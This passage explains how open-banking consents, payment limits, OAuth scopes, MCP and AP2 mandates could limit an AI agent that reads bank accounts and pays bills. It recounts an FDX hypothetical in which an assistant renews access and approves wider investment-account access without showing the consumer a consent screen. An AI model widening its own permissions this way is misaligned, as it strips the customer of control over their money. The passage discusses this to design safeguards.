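The same arrangement can answer other questions, such as whether a customer's income covered their bills last month. In Australia, an approved company may, with the consumer's consent, confirm or deny something, or provide simple information, to someone outside the data-sharing system, according to *CDR insights*, guidance from the country's privacy regulator, the OAIC. It may do this only to verify the consumer's identity, their account balance, or details of money entering or leaving their accounts. The Data Standards Body's *Insight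 disclosure consents* adds that an answer based on more than one transaction may not include the amount or date of any individual one.

That restriction doesn't stop an agent from subtracting one answer from another. Suppose an agent asks for total spending from 1 to 14 March, then from 1 to 15 March. The difference is what the customer spent on the 15th, and if they made only one payment that day, the agent has its exact amount. A designer can prevent this by offering only fixed periods that don't overlap, such as calendar months.

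Another option is to blur the balance by rounding it or adding random noise. *Atlas-X Equity Financing* (2024) describes how a bank adds noise to data it publishes about securities it wants to trade. The noise makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the bank's positions rose or fell over short periods, but the published figures still follow the true ones over longer periods. A blurred bank balance could similarly hide an £11.99 subscription but still show that a customer was sliding into debt. It would be less useful for checking whether the rent will clear, because a few pounds may matter. If the aggregator adds fresh noise to each reading, the agent can average many readings to recover the true balance, so even a blurred balance needs a limit on how often the agent can read it.

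## How permission to pay is separated and limited

Even the widest permission to read an account does not let a company move money out of it. A UK access token for reading is labelled "accounts", but a company needs one labelled "payments" to make variable recurring payments, according to Open Banking Limited's *Variable Recurring Payments API Profile*. Single payments also need a "payments" token. The bank refuses any payment order that an agent sends with a reading token.

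A company's registration with the bank determines which labels it may request, so it can't simply ask the customer for the other token. A company registered only to read accounts has to change its registration before it can start payments, which requires a different licence.

### What each licence requires

Under PSD2, a company that only reads accounts must register with a national regulator, while one that starts payments needs full authorisation as a payment institution. The UK kept this distinction in its Payment Services Regulations 2017, with the FCA as the regulator.

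| Requirement | Account information service | Payment initiation service |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator's approval | Registration, if the company offers no other payment service | Authorisation as a payment institution |
| Initial capital | None | At least €50,000 |
| Insurance, or a comparable guarantee | Covers unauthorised or fraudulent access to account data, or use of it | Covers unauthorised payments, and payments that go wrong, arrive late or never happen |
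| Customer's money | May not move it | May start a payment but may not hold the money |

Registration is less demanding than authorisation, but an applicant still has to give the regulator a business plan and explain how it handles security incidents and protects sensitive data.

Companies that initiate payments need only €50,000 in capital because they just pass orders to the bank, which moves the money. Companies that carry out transfers themselves generally need €125,000. If faulty software sent thousands of wrong payments, €50,000 would not cover much of the loss, so the insurance is probably the more important protection.

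In the EU, a company also has to identify itself to the bank with a digital certificate that states its role. The bank can therefore reject a payment order without checking the token if the certificate lists the company only as an account information service.

These licences apply to companies rather than software, so if a company holds both, licensing law doesn't stop its agent from reading an account and paying from it in the same task. To keep reading and paying separate, the company has to store the token for each in a separate program and give the agent only the token it needs.

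### A single payment, step by step

Amazon lets UK shoppers pay straight from a bank account through TrueLayer, a payment initiation service, according to The Payments Association's *The state of open banking payments in the UK in 2026* (2026). After placing an order, the shopper goes to their banking app to approve the payment. For a £42.50 order from any online shop, the UK sequence is similar to the one for permission to read:

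1. Consent. The payment initiation service tells the bank the amount, the shop's account details and the payment reference.
2. Redirect. The shopper moves to the bank's app or website.
3. Authentication. The bank displays the amount and the payee. The shopper chooses an account, if the service hasn't already named one, and passes strong customer authentication.
4. Access token. The service obtains a token tied to this consent.
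5. Payment order. The service sends the order, and the bank checks that it matches what the shopper approved. The consent covers one payment, so another order needs a new approval.

The third step includes a safeguard called dynamic linking, which ties the customer's authentication to one amount and one payee. The European Commission's technical standards require the bank to make the customer aware of both. Authentication then produces a code specific to that amount and payee, which becomes invalid if either changes. If an agent, or a criminal who has broken into its software, changes £42.50 to £425 or substitutes another account number, the customer's approval no longer counts. PSD2 also forbids payment initiation services from changing the amount, the payee or any other feature of the payment.

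Dynamic linking makes sure that the bank pays what the customer approved. It doesn't check whether the agent chose the right payee. An agent that took the payee's bank details from a forged invoice would present the forger's account for approval, and a hurried customer might accept it.

The technical standards also allow one approval for a batch of payments, provided the authentication code is specific to the batch's total and its payees. If the bank supports batches, an agent with five bills to pay could in principle present them together. But the code doesn't have to be specific to the amount each payee receives, so a careful designer would show the customer each amount and have the software check that none has changed.

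Single payments still made up 32.43 million, or about 81%, of the open-banking payments that Open Banking Limited reported for June 2026. Single payments suit an agent that prepares a payment and waits for a person to approve it. An agent that has to pay a bill when its user isn't available to approve it needs a standing permission.

### The limits on a variable recurring payment

To set up a variable recurring payment, the customer and the company agree on its limits. The company sends these to the bank, which shows them to the customer. As with permission to read, the customer can accept or reject the whole consent but can't change parts of it at the bank. The customer authenticates once, when accepting the consent.

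A consent normally sets out:

- the payee's account
- the maximum for any one payment
- the limit for a period, such as a week, a month or a year
- the start and end dates.

Suppose a customer lets an agent pay an electricity supplier up to £100 at a time and £250 per calendar month, for the first half of 2027. Apart from the supplier's account details, the main part of the consent would look something like this:

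```
"ControlParameters": {
  "ValidFromDateTime": "2027-01-01T00:00:00+00:00",
  "ValidToDateTime": "2027-06-30T23:59:59+01:00",
  "MaximumIndividualAmount": {"Amount": "100.00", "Currency": "GBP"},
  "PeriodicLimits": [
    {
      "PeriodType": "Month",
      "PeriodAlignment": "Calendar",
      "Amount": "250.00",
      "Currency": "GBP"
    }
  ]
}
```

The bank checks each payment order against the payee, the dates, the maximum per payment and the total so far that month.

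| Date | Payment order | Month's total if the bank pays | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 January | £90 | £90 | Paid |
| 14 January | £95 | £185 | Paid |
| 22 January | £80 | £265 | Refused |
| 23 January | £65 | £250 | Paid |
| 1 February | £80 | £80 | Paid |

The £80 order on 22 January is below the maximum per payment, but it fails because it would take the month's total to £265, which is over the monthly limit. No money moves, so the £65 order the next day is still within that limit. An order for £110 would fail on any date because it is above the maximum per payment.

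The maximum per payment gives less protection than it seems to, because an agent can split a £180 charge into two payments of £90. The period limit caps the loss. This consent allows at most £1,500 over the six months, all of it to one supplier. Within that cap, the bank cannot tell whether a payment is correct, so if the agent pays the same £90 bill twice, both payments go through.

A calendar limit also resets overnight, so the agent could pay £250 on 31 January and another £250 on 1 February. A weekly limit of £100 in the same consent would cap the total for those two days at £200, even if a new week started on 1 February.

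The period can instead run from the date the consent starts. The choice matters when a customer signs up partway through a month, because banks normally reduce a calendar limit in proportion to the days left in the first month. Under a calendar limit of £250, a consent that began on 16 April, with 15 of the month's 30 days left, would have a limit of £125 for April. The £90 payment would pass and the £95 one would fail, which might confuse a customer who remembers agreeing to £250.

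Each set of limits covers only its own consent. Open Banking Limited's *Domestic VRP consents* requires banks to let a customer have several consents on one account, even with the same company. A customer who approves £250 a month each for electricity, water and council tax has authorised £750 a month in total, but may never have been shown that figure. An agent that manages several bills therefore needs an overall limit in its own software.

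### What the company learns, and how long the permission lasts

A variable recurring payment consent also allows funds checks, and because the consent is ongoing, the company can repeat them without involving the customer again. By checking different amounts, it could work out the customer's balance. A bank reveals much less if it answers only for amounts the consent would allow. With a £100 maximum, the company couldn't tell a balance of £150 from one of £15,000.

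The end date matters more for permission to pay than for permission to read. Under the UK standard, a payment token must last as long as the consent, whereas a reading token may expire after 90 days. The bank may cancel the payment token if it suspects fraud, but not merely because the company hasn't used it, according to Open Banking Limited's *Variable Recurring Payments / Sweeping FAQs*. The company is responsible for managing dormant consents. If a customer stops using an agent and forgets about it, its permission to pay could easily outlast its permission to read. The sample consent in Modulr's *VRP consent*, developer documentation from a payments company, lasts six months, which seems a sensible length for a new agent.

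Variable recurring payments are not available on accounts where two or more people must approve each payment. A charity that requires two signatures therefore can't give an agent this permission on that account, and doing so would perhaps be unwise anyway, because the agent could make payments that two people hadn't each approved.

### When a consent leaves out the payee or the limits

The UK standard allows looser consents for payments to businesses. If the bank and the payment initiation service have a suitable contract, the consent can leave out the payee, the limits or both, and the service supplies the missing details when it makes each payment.

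Who authenticates each payment then becomes important. A consent can specify one or both of these methods:

- No authentication. The company can pay while the customer is away. The bank relies on an exemption from strong customer authentication, such as the one for payees on the customer's trusted list. A separate exemption for recurring payments wouldn't help, because it requires the same amount each time.
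- Authentication by the company. The payment initiation service checks the customer itself, under a contract with the bank. Open Banking Limited explains that this gives explicit consent to each payment and dynamically links the amount and the payee, which is why the standing limits can be more flexible.

Leaving the payee open is reasonable if the customer approves each payment, and unattended payments are reasonable if the payee and limits are fixed. Allowing unattended payments to an open payee would remove most of the protection. The standard leaves much of this to private contracts, and a "variable recurring payment" doesn't necessarily have a named payee or a spending limit, so anyone assessing a payment agent should ask to see the consent itself.

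The sample commercial consent in Modulr's *Creating a cVRP Consent* is tighter. It names the business and limits payments to £250 each and £1,000 per calendar month. It also specifies whether payments may be made while the customer is using the service ("in session"), while they are away ("off session"), or both. A cautious designer could allow only in-session payments at first and add off-session payments once the agent has proved reliable.

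### Sweeping between a customer's own accounts

Sweeping is the use of variable recurring payments to move money between accounts that belong to the same person or legal entity. Typical uses are moving spare cash into savings and paying off a credit card. The UK's nine largest banks must support it under the Competition and Markets Authority's order. Consent for sweeping must specify the destination account, and the company can't change it afterwards.

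An agent that manages someone's cash would often need to sweep money between that person's accounts, but Open Banking Limited counts a transfer as sweeping only if the money comes from a personal or business current account. Moving £200 out of savings so that Friday's rent will clear therefore doesn't count, even though both accounts belong to the customer. The agent could instead move the money from a second current account.

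The rules on destinations also exclude some transfers that a customer might consider their own. Sweeping cannot be used for shopping, so Buy Now Pay Later accounts and hire-purchase agreements are unlikely to qualify. It cannot be used for investments either. A company may sweep money into a cash savings account, and the customer may later decide to invest it, but the sweep must not trigger the investment automatically. An agent that follows a standing instruction to save spare cash and then invest it would probably break this rule, even if each transfer looked acceptable by itself.

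The payment initiation service asserts that a payment counts as sweeping and must be able to prove it if asked. The bank doesn't have to establish this itself. If the bank disagrees, the two companies try to settle the matter, and Open Banking Limited can investigate and make a recommendation. In the meantime, Open Banking Limited expects banks not to cut off the service's access on their own initiative.

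Sweeping is a good first payment permission for an agent because a mistake leaves the money in the customer's name. But if the agent sweeps £500 into savings on Thursday, the rent payment may fail on Friday, and some savings accounts delay withdrawals.

### Commercial payments and the UK Payments Initiative

An AI agent that pays bills would need commercial variable recurring payments, which go from a customer to a business or other organisation. These have taken longer to introduce, though the FCA had expected consumers to be able to use them for utility, government and financial services payments during 2025. According to The Payments Association, the first was made in November 2025 and involved Kroo Bank, the energy supplier Utilita, Visa and the payments company Tink.

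The UK Payments Initiative (UKPI) launched a shared scheme for these payments on 2 June 2026 (FF News, *UK Banks and Fintechs Join Forces to Launch New Payment Scheme*, 2026). UKPI's managing director, Koch, writes in *Building the next chapter of UK payments* (2026) that the company's shareholders are the nine largest banks and 16 payment initiation services. Koch says the scheme's rulebook covers how participants handle payments, who communicates with customers and who is liable.

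The scheme has started with payments that carry relatively little risk, such as those to utilities, regulated financial companies, government, railways and charities. An agent could use it to pay an electricity bill but not yet for general shopping. UKPI is working on a second wave covering retail payments, which bring disputes over faulty goods, missing deliveries and bankrupt sellers. Payments Intelligence's *Payments regulation and infrastructure* notes that this wave has no date and no settled model for fees or customer protection.

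Fees may affect how agents behave. An independent committee sets the access fee that the payment initiation service pays the customer's bank for each transaction, according to the *Prioritisation Statement* from the FCA and the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR). An early proposal for the retail wave was 3p to 11p per payment, though a later one favoured a percentage of the value. Unlike a percentage, a flat fee would discourage an agent from splitting a bill into many small payments.

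UKPI does not seem to have published the number of payments made through its scheme. Economists advising UKPI expected the first wave to reach only about 1.2% of the potential market for recurring payments after five years and 3.4% after ten, and the two regulators considered these estimates appropriate.

The number of sweeping payments rose by 98% in 2025, compared with 52% for single payments, according to Open Banking Limited's *Open banking in 2025*. The FCA's *Commercial variable recurring payments* (2025) reported that variable recurring payments of all kinds made up 16% of open-banking payments. By June 2026, sweeping alone accounted for 19%.

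These figures show that customers and banks can use standing payment permissions on a large scale. But nearly all the experience comes from people moving money between their own accounts, usually through software with fixed rules, so it offers little evidence about how well the limits would contain an agent that chooses when to pay a business and how much.

### One consent for paying and reading in the UAE

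In the United Arab Emirates, a single consent can cover both making a payment and reading some account data. Nebras, which operates the country's open-finance platform, sets out the rules in *Account Permissions in a Payment Consent*. A company that requests a payment consent can add up to three reading permissions, which cover basic account information, full account details and balances. It then uses the same access token to pay and to read.

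The token's label, called its scope, depends on the permissions in the consent. A consent for payment alone has the scope "payments openid" ("openid" relates to the sign-in system), while one that includes any of the three reading permissions has "accounts payments openid". The platform rejects a request that asks for the reading permissions but leaves "accounts" out of the scope.

Nebras says this arrangement lets the company show customers which account they are about to pay from and whether it has enough money. An agent that reads the balance first could avoid a failed payment or an unplanned overdraft. In the UK, the agent would have to rely on a yes-or-no funds check or ask the customer for a second consent.

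The combined consent lets the company read data only from the accounts the customer has chosen, and only until the payment consent ends. It never covers transactions, saved payees or statements, which require a separate data-sharing consent.

A company needs to see the balance for only a few seconds before a single purchase, but if the consent's end date is set to cover a year of bills, the company can read the balance all year and work out some of the customer's spending from changes in it. Anyone who steals the token can also see how much money is available before trying to take it. The reading permissions are optional, so the designer of a bill-paying agent can leave them out or use them only in consents that expire quickly.

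### Few standard ways to pay in North America

The separation is much sharper in North America, because most banks there offer third parties no standard way to make payments. FDX (2026), summarizing an industry webinar on AI agents, says that most of the region's data providers have not built tools for third parties to act on a customer's behalf, except in individually negotiated partnerships. OpenAI's read-only link to American bank accounts fits this pattern.

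A read-only connection is safer than one that can make payments, but customers who want an agent to pay their bills will look for another way to do it. They might give it a card or a digital wallet, which have their own limits and protections. They might also give it their online-banking password, which bypasses graded permissions. FDX reports that some popular AI tools refuse to log in to a bank with a customer's password, but open-source tools can still do it. Banks say this traffic is rising and is harder to detect than older, large-scale scraping.

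FDX lists the difference between reading account data and acting on an account among seven problems that AI raises for its members, and asks whether agents will increase the pressure for a standard way to pay. Its members are also discussing finer access controls and a framework for limited delegation to agents. Until they agree on such a framework, a designer in the United States or Canada can usually get narrow permission to read data through the bank's interface, but has to get payment limits from another source.

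## Turning a task into graded permissions for an agent

Suppose a customer in the UK gives an agent one instruction: keep £300 in the current account, pay an electricity bill of up to £180 a month, and look for savings. No single open-banking permission covers all of that. A designer could request everything the agent might conceivably need, but the agent would then have years of transactions and a loosely limited power to pay. Working through the task in five steps gives it much less:

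1. Split the task into operations that a bank can answer or refuse. "Read this balance" and "pay this company £142.30" are operations. "Look after my money" isn't.
2. Give each operation the lowest permission tier that suffices.
3. Set limits on amount, payee, frequency and time.
4. Decide which steps need a person's approval.
5. Leave any change to the permissions to the customer. The agent may ask for wider access but must have no way of granting it to itself.

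On the fourth step, Mills expects financial companies to automate routine tasks that are easy to reverse and to keep stronger controls on valuable or consequential ones. The same rule would suit a household. Approval is also the fallback when the designer can't set a useful limit in advance, for example because the payee isn't known yet. But Mills warns that oversight weakens when reviewers are overloaded or rely too readily on the AI's output. A user who gets ten approval requests a day will probably approve them all without checking them carefully.

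### The ladder

Seven permission tiers cover most of what an agent might do with a bank account. They are ordered roughly from least to most potential harm.

| Tier | What the agent can do | Open-banking counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Funds check | Learn whether a stated amount is available | Partial: it comes with payment services, so a company that only reads accounts can't use it |
| Balance | Read the balance | Yes, if the company requests only that |
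| Transactions | Read the list of payments in and out | Yes, with finer choices in the UK |
| Transfers between own accounts | Move money that stays in the customer's name | Partial: UK sweeping, from current accounts only |
| Capped payments to a named payee | Pay one business within limits, unattended | Partial: UK commercial variable recurring payments, so far for a few sectors |
| Payments to a new payee | Prepare a payment that the customer approves each time | Yes: the ordinary single payment |
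| Changes to the permission itself | Raise a limit, add a payee or extend an end date | None: the customer has to authorise a new consent |

The order is debatable in places. A customer who is hiding their spending from an abusive partner may care far more about who sees their transactions than about a £50 transfer into savings. A person approves each payment to a new payee, but these payments still rank above capped payments because no payee restriction or monthly limit protects the customer if they tap "accept" without reading.

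The designer should grant each tier of permissions separately, with its own end date. A higher tier shouldn't include the ones below it, because an agent that pays the electricity bill doesn't need to read the customer's transactions.

### The household's permissions

The customer's instruction turns into five operations.

| Operation | Permission | Limits | The customer's part |
|---|---|---|---|
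| Notice when the current account falls below £300 | Balance of that account only | One reading a day, for six months | Receives a warning |
| Top it up from savings | Single payment | The shortfall | Approves each transfer |
| Pay the electricity bill | Capped payments to the supplier | £180 per payment and per calendar month, for a year | Reviews the payments monthly |
| Look for savings | Detailed outgoing transactions | 13 months of history, readable for one week | Decides what to cancel |
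| Change any of these | None | None | Authorises a new consent |

A funds check won't work for the £300 minimum, because companies that only read accounts can't use one and it normally includes the overdraft. The agent needs either the balance or just a threshold alert from a program that reads the balance for it.

The instruction also implies a second operation, because keeping £300 in the account means moving money in when the balance runs low. UK sweeping can't take money out of savings, so the customer has to approve each top-up.

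Paying the bill can also conflict with the £300 minimum. If the balance is £430 and the bill is £142.30, paying it leaves £287.70, which is £12.30 below the minimum. The bank will pay anyway, because a variable recurring payment has limits on payee, amount and dates but none on what remains in the account. The company's software has to check the remaining balance before it sends the payment order, and a card purchase a minute later could still take the account below £300. The designer should treat the £300 as a target and ask the customer in advance whether keeping the minimum or paying the bill on time matters more.

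To look for savings, the agent needs the widest reading permission, but only briefly. It must see who received each payment, which basic transaction data doesn't show, but it doesn't need to see the customer's income. Thirteen months of history should include every annual renewal. This permission needs a separate consent, or the agent would keep access to the transactions for as long as it monitors the balance. This part of the job is also the most likely to grow, since an agent that finds an expensive insurance policy may request access to much more than the payments for it.

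### The greatest possible loss

The permission to pay the electricity bill is a mandate, meaning a recorded, checkable statement of what someone has authorised another party to do, with limits and an end date. The most it can cost the customer is:

limit per period × number of periods before someone notices

If the customer checks every month and cancels at the first wrong payment, that is £180. If nobody checks for a year, it is 12 × £180, or £2,160.

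These figures assume that every payment is entirely wrong, which could happen if the consent named a fraudster's account from the start. If only the amounts are wrong, the loss is smaller. An agent that pays £180 a month against bills of £120 overpays by £720 in a year, which the customer should be able to get back from the supplier.

The £180 figure also depends on when the customer checks. The limit resets on the first of each month, so someone who checks on the 15th could find one wrong payment from 20 January and another from 5 February, £360 in total. Checking on the last day of the month avoids this.

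A designer can reduce the unchecked loss without blocking a large winter bill. If the customer's bills come to about £1,500 a year, the consent could add a yearly limit of £1,600 to the monthly one, which cuts the worst-case loss by £560. Shortening the mandate also helps, since three months of payments can't exceed £540 even if the customer forgets about it.

The limits on separate mandates add up. If the customer also lets the agent pay up to £60 a month for water and £40 for broadband, the agent can spend up to £280 a month, or £3,360 over a year if nobody checks, although no single limit is above £180.

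Dakota, a payments platform for stablecoins (digital tokens that track the value of a currency), explains the same problem in its developer instructions. Three payees who share a monthly limit of 10,000 can receive 10,000 in total, but if each has a separate limit of 10,000, they can receive 30,000. Adding a fourth payee then raises the total to 40,000 "without any amount field changing". Dakota therefore advises developers to set the shared limit if they want to know the total exposure from the rule alone.

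With UK consents, only the company's own software can apply a shared limit. This fails if the customer uses agents from two different companies, because neither company can count the other's payments. One solution that needs no new technology is for the customer to open a separate current account for bills, without an overdraft, and pay in a fixed sum each month. The agents together can't spend more than the account holds, as long as none of them has permission to top it up.

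### Who may change the permission

An agent that can approve its own requests has no real limits. FDX's *Agentic AI, Open Finance, & Technical Standards* (2026) gives a hypothetical example of how this could happen gradually. A consumer asks an AI assistant to connect a bank account to an app and "keep it connected". Twelve months later, the assistant renews the access without asking. Six months after that, the app requests access to investment accounts, and the assistant approves because the request seems to fit the consumer's goals. Each approval follows plausibly from the original instruction, but the consumer never sees a consent screen after the first one.

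To prevent this, the customer has to approve changes somewhere the agent can't operate, such as the bank's app on a phone the agent doesn't control. Dakota enforces a similar separation with digital signatures. Approving or cancelling a mandate requires a signature from someone other than the signer whom the mandate restricts. The rule on cancelling may be stricter than a household needs, since an agent that gives up access does little harm unless a bill goes unpaid.

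Even a change the customer approves can weaken a spending limit by restarting the count. Suppose the agent spends its full monthly limit of £180 on 3 March, and on 11 March the customer replaces the consent with a new one on the same terms. In the UK, the new consent has its own count. The bank would normally reduce the first month's limit to £121.94 for the 21 days remaining, so up to £301.94 could leave the account in March. Dakota avoids this by carrying over earlier spending when someone amends a mandate. If the amendment changes the type of payee, the mandate must also state an overall ceiling.

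### Why plain scopes are too coarse

Open banking's access tokens generally follow OAuth, a framework for giving software limited access to an account without sharing its password. A token's scope is a list of short labels, such as "accounts" or "payments". These labels can express "read this person's profile" but not "transfer 45 euros to Merchant A", an example from *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell. A designer could invent a label such as "pay-electricity-180", but would then need a new one for every customer and every limit.

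The UK standard works around this by keeping the details in a separate consent record. Rich Authorization Requests, also known as RFC 9396, put them in the authorisation request itself, as structured data. For the household, a request to read balances and pay one electricity bill might look like this, with an invented supplier and account:

```
[
  {
    "type": "account_information",
    "actions": ["list_accounts", "read_balances"]
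  },
  {
    "type": "payment_initiation",
    "actions": ["initiate", "status"],
    "instructedAmount": {"currency": "GBP", "amount": "142.30"},
    "creditorName": "Example Energy",
    "creditorAccount": {"iban": "GB00EXAM00000000000000"}
  }
]
```

The customer sees these details before agreeing, and the bank enforces them. Reading transactions would require a separate action, "read_transactions", which this request leaves out. The token response also lists the details granted, so an auditor can learn more from it than from a UK token labelled "accounts".

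Several of the standard's rules matter for an agent:

- Values within one block multiply. A block that lists two actions and two kinds of data grants all four combinations. If a designer put "read" and "pay" in one block with the current account and the savings account, the agent could pay from both. Separate blocks prevent this.
- The bank must reject any field it doesn't recognise. If the designer adds a monthly limit that the bank doesn't support, the request fails, which is much safer than a bank that silently ignores the limit.
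- A company can request a token that carries less than the customer approved. It could hold approval for balances, transactions and a payment, but give the agent a token that only lists accounts until the task needs more.

The standard supplies the format but leaves most of the vocabulary to each bank or banking scheme. For instance, it has no common field for "£180 a month". Lodderstedt and colleagues acknowledge that it also has no general method for deciding whether a new request is wider than an old one, because that depends on what each field means. A bank therefore needs its own rules to detect when an agent is asking for wider permissions.

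*OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) proposes a way for software to look up which kinds of detail a bank accepts in a request and to learn what a rejected request was missing. This would help an agent connect to an unfamiliar bank. The proposal, from an author at Raiffeisen Bank International, is still a draft.

Open-finance systems in several countries, including the UAE, already use Rich Authorization Requests, according to Nordic APIs' *Can AI Agents Work With Open Finance?* The article suggests adding the customer's instruction in ordinary language, such as "move money from my current account when the account balance exceeds GBP 5000". The instruction would be a useful record of what the customer wanted, but a bank couldn't reliably enforce it. Nordic APIs concedes that a real design would need to put more of the behaviour in structured fields. In its example, the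 agent is also meant to move surplus cash into a stocks and shares account, which the UK's rules on sweeping don't allow.

### The Model Context Protocol

Many agents use external services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI systems to tools and data. A bank or aggregator could run an MCP server with one tool for reading a balance and another for making a payment.

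The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* rules (July 2026 version) make authorisation optional. When a web-based server supports it, the sequence resembles open-banking consent. The agent's software contacts the server without a token, and the server rejects the request, usually listing the scopes it requires. The user then approves access in a browser, and the software receives a token that works only at that server.

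MCP relies on plain scopes and does not list Rich Authorization Requests among its supporting standards. The server's operator can write a £180 limit into its own code, but the protocol has no standard way to express one. Mills likewise finds that MCP lacks clear mandate structures, strong identity guarantees and strong audit standards, because its designers built it for general use rather than regulated finance.

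The way an agent gets more access is a bigger problem for graded permissions. If a token doesn't cover a request, the server lists the missing scopes, and the agent's software asks the user for a new token that combines them with all the scopes it requested before. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) presents this as a clarification that suits long-running work. Combining the scopes spares the user from approving the same thing twice. But the household's agent would start with access to balances, add transactions when it looked for savings, and add payments when the bill arrived. It would then hold one token for all three, and nothing in this process would remove its access to transactions after a week.

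Using different servers for reading account data and making payments would help keep the two permissions separate, because a token for one server doesn't work at the other. The designer should also make the payment token expire soon and not let the agent renew it.

MCP's term for this process is "step-up authorization", which bank staff may misread because a step-up in banking usually means checking again that the customer is present. In MCP, it only means adding scopes. WorkOS, which sells login software, gives the example of an agent that deletes a company's database using a permission the user granted three hours earlier. The token is valid, so the request goes through, and the server has no standard way to require a person to confirm the deletion first.

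For payments, the bank can fill this gap. Nordic APIs points to an existing method called Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication, in which the bank contacts the customer separately for approval, for instance on their phone, while the agent waits. That would suit the top-up from savings. The customer wouldn't need to have the agent open, and the agent would not be involved in the approval.

### Signed mandates: AP2 and Verifiable Intent

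Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) puts the customer's limits into a digitally signed document that is sent with the payment. A shop or payment company can check the signature and the limits without having to trust the agent.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* uses two kinds of mandate. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how it may pay. If the customer is present, they see the final purchase and approve it. If they are not, the process has three stages:

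1. The customer approves a set of limits, called an open mandate. It contains the agent's public key, so other software can't use it.
2. When the agent finds a purchase that fits, it creates a closed mandate for that exact purchase and signs it with its own key.
3. The companies involved compare the closed mandate with the limits in the open one, and refuse the purchase if it doesn't comply.

AP2 requires ordinary, predictable code to carry out these checks and doesn't allow a language model to be involved in the screen where the customer approves a mandate. These are probably its most useful rules for a designer of any payment system. Under them, an agent that has misunderstood its task or read hostile text can propose a bad payment but can't alter the approval screen or the check.

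AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* also requires the agent to restate what it thinks the customer wants before the customer approves an unattended purchase. A shop that is unsure whether it can meet the request can require the customer to return and confirm it.

AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the available limits, which include allowed payees, a range of amounts, a frequency, a total budget and a range of dates. The household's electricity mandate would contain something like this:

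```
"constraints": [
  {"type": "payment.allowed_payees",
   "allowed": [{"id": "supplier_1", "name": "Example Energy"}]},
  {"type": "payment.amount_range", "currency": "GBP", "max": 18000},
  {"type": "payment.agent_recurrence",
   "frequency": "MONTHLY", "max_occurrences": 12},
  {"type": "payment.budget", "currency": "GBP", "max": 1600.00}
]
```

The maximum payment is 18000 because the specification defines that field in pence or cents. But the specification's short example of the field is 100.50, which looks like dollars. The specification also doesn't give a unit for the budget field. If the designer writes 18000 to mean pence and another company's software reads it as pounds, the customer's £180 limit becomes £18,000. Anyone using AP2 should test both fields with a payment just above the limit.

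The budget applies to one mandate, so AP2 has the same problem as UK consents when a customer signs several. The budget also works only if somebody keeps a running total, because the customer's signature proves that the budget was set at £1,600 but not how much the agent has already spent. Without a running total, an agent could make a £180 payment every day, and each one would pass the check on its amount. Farigate, a small company whose software checks agents' payments, records AP2's budget and frequency limits but doesn't yet enforce them.

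AP2 isn't ready to replace a variable recurring payment. Its first version supports cards and other methods in which the seller collects the money, and bank transfers are planned for later. The electricity supplier would also have to take part, because each payment mandate refers to a checkout that the seller has signed. AP2 has no mandate for reading an account, so the household would still need open banking to share its balance and transactions.

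Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google and has released the specification as open source. Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets login standards, explains that AP2 defines how a customer's consent is stated and shared, while Verifiable Intent defines how companies prove and check it. Both are now with the FIDO Alliance for further work.

Verifiable Intent has two modes. In Immediate mode, the customer confirms the final details and the agent only passes them on, so the record has two layers. In Autonomous mode, the customer sets limits and the agent chooses the products, so a third layer records the agent's decisions. In a dispute, the layers could help separate what the customer authorised from what the agent chose. Each company sees only the parts of the record it needs.

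Neither system has a standard way to say "keep £300 in the account". Verifiable Intent's limits cover things such as shops, items, payees, amounts and budgets, according to a draft submitted to the IETF, the body that publishes internet standards. According to a later version of the draft, these limits all describe the transaction and not the circumstances around it, such as whether the account has enough money. The draft proposes a new family of limits for such conditions. Until banks or payment companies adopt something similar, the £300 minimum depends on the agent operator's software.

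### Access and autonomy are different scales

The ladder grades what an agent can access, whereas the five-step spectrum in the Mills review grades what the person still does.

| The person's role | Mills's example | In the household |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The AI summarises product terms | The agent explains the electricity tariff |
| Collaborator | The AI compares savings products with the person's input | The customer and agent go through last month's spending together |
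| Consultant | The AI builds a switching plan and asks for preferences | The agent lists subscriptions worth cancelling |
| Approver | The AI prepares a transfer for approval | The agent prepares a top-up from savings |
| Observer | The AI carries out approved actions and logs them | The agent monitors the balance and pays the electricity bill |

A task often ranks high on autonomy and low on access, or the reverse. When the agent monitors the balance, it works alone for months but sees one figure a day. When it looks for subscriptions to cancel, the customer makes every decision, but the agent sees over a year of spending. A company that calls its product "only an assistant" has told the customer about the product's autonomy but not its access. A designer should record both for each operation.

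Variable recurring payments already let software pay for months after one approval, and they suit the household's electricity bill. Mills therefore overstates the problem in arguing that open-banking consent can't accommodate an agent acting over days or weeks because it requires a person to click "approve". Mills argues more convincingly that the UK has no standard framework for delegating a wider set of actions to an agent. The household needs at least three standing or temporary consents, plus a new approval for each top-up, and only the company's software links them.

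### What current products let users choose

ChatGPT's read-only bank link offers both main reading tiers of the ladder but no payment tiers. OpenAI's Dots agents pay through a separate wallet. A household in the United States could use the bank link to look for savings but would have to pay the electricity bill some other way.

Dakota's platform, which serves businesses rather than bank customers, offers much finer control over payments. A mandate can limit the total amount, the amount per payee and the number of payments in a period. Each period follows the calendar in Coordinated Universal Time, whatever the customer's time zone. A payment made in Britain at 12:30 am on 1 July would therefore count towards June, and the platform would refuse it if June's limit had already run out. A household product with the same rule should show customers when each month's limit resets in their local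 time.

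## When the task outgrows the permission

An open-banking request starts with the reason a company needs the data. This suits an app with a fixed purpose. To use FDX's examples, a budgeting app needs transactions and a payment wallet needs balances, so each company can work out its permissions before the first customer signs up. But an AI agent's purpose depends on what the user asks it to do. The same customer might use one assistant for a budget today, a mortgage comparison tomorrow and a tax question in three months, and each job needs different data.

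### A budgeting assistant and a question about insurance

To illustrate the problem, FDX describes an assistant that has permission to read a current account's transactions for budgeting. The customer then asks it whether they are paying too much for insurance. The assistant decides that it needs the full account history, including insurance payments that its permission doesn't cover. A traditional app would need a new registration and a new consent for this job, but the customer has only asked the same assistant another question.

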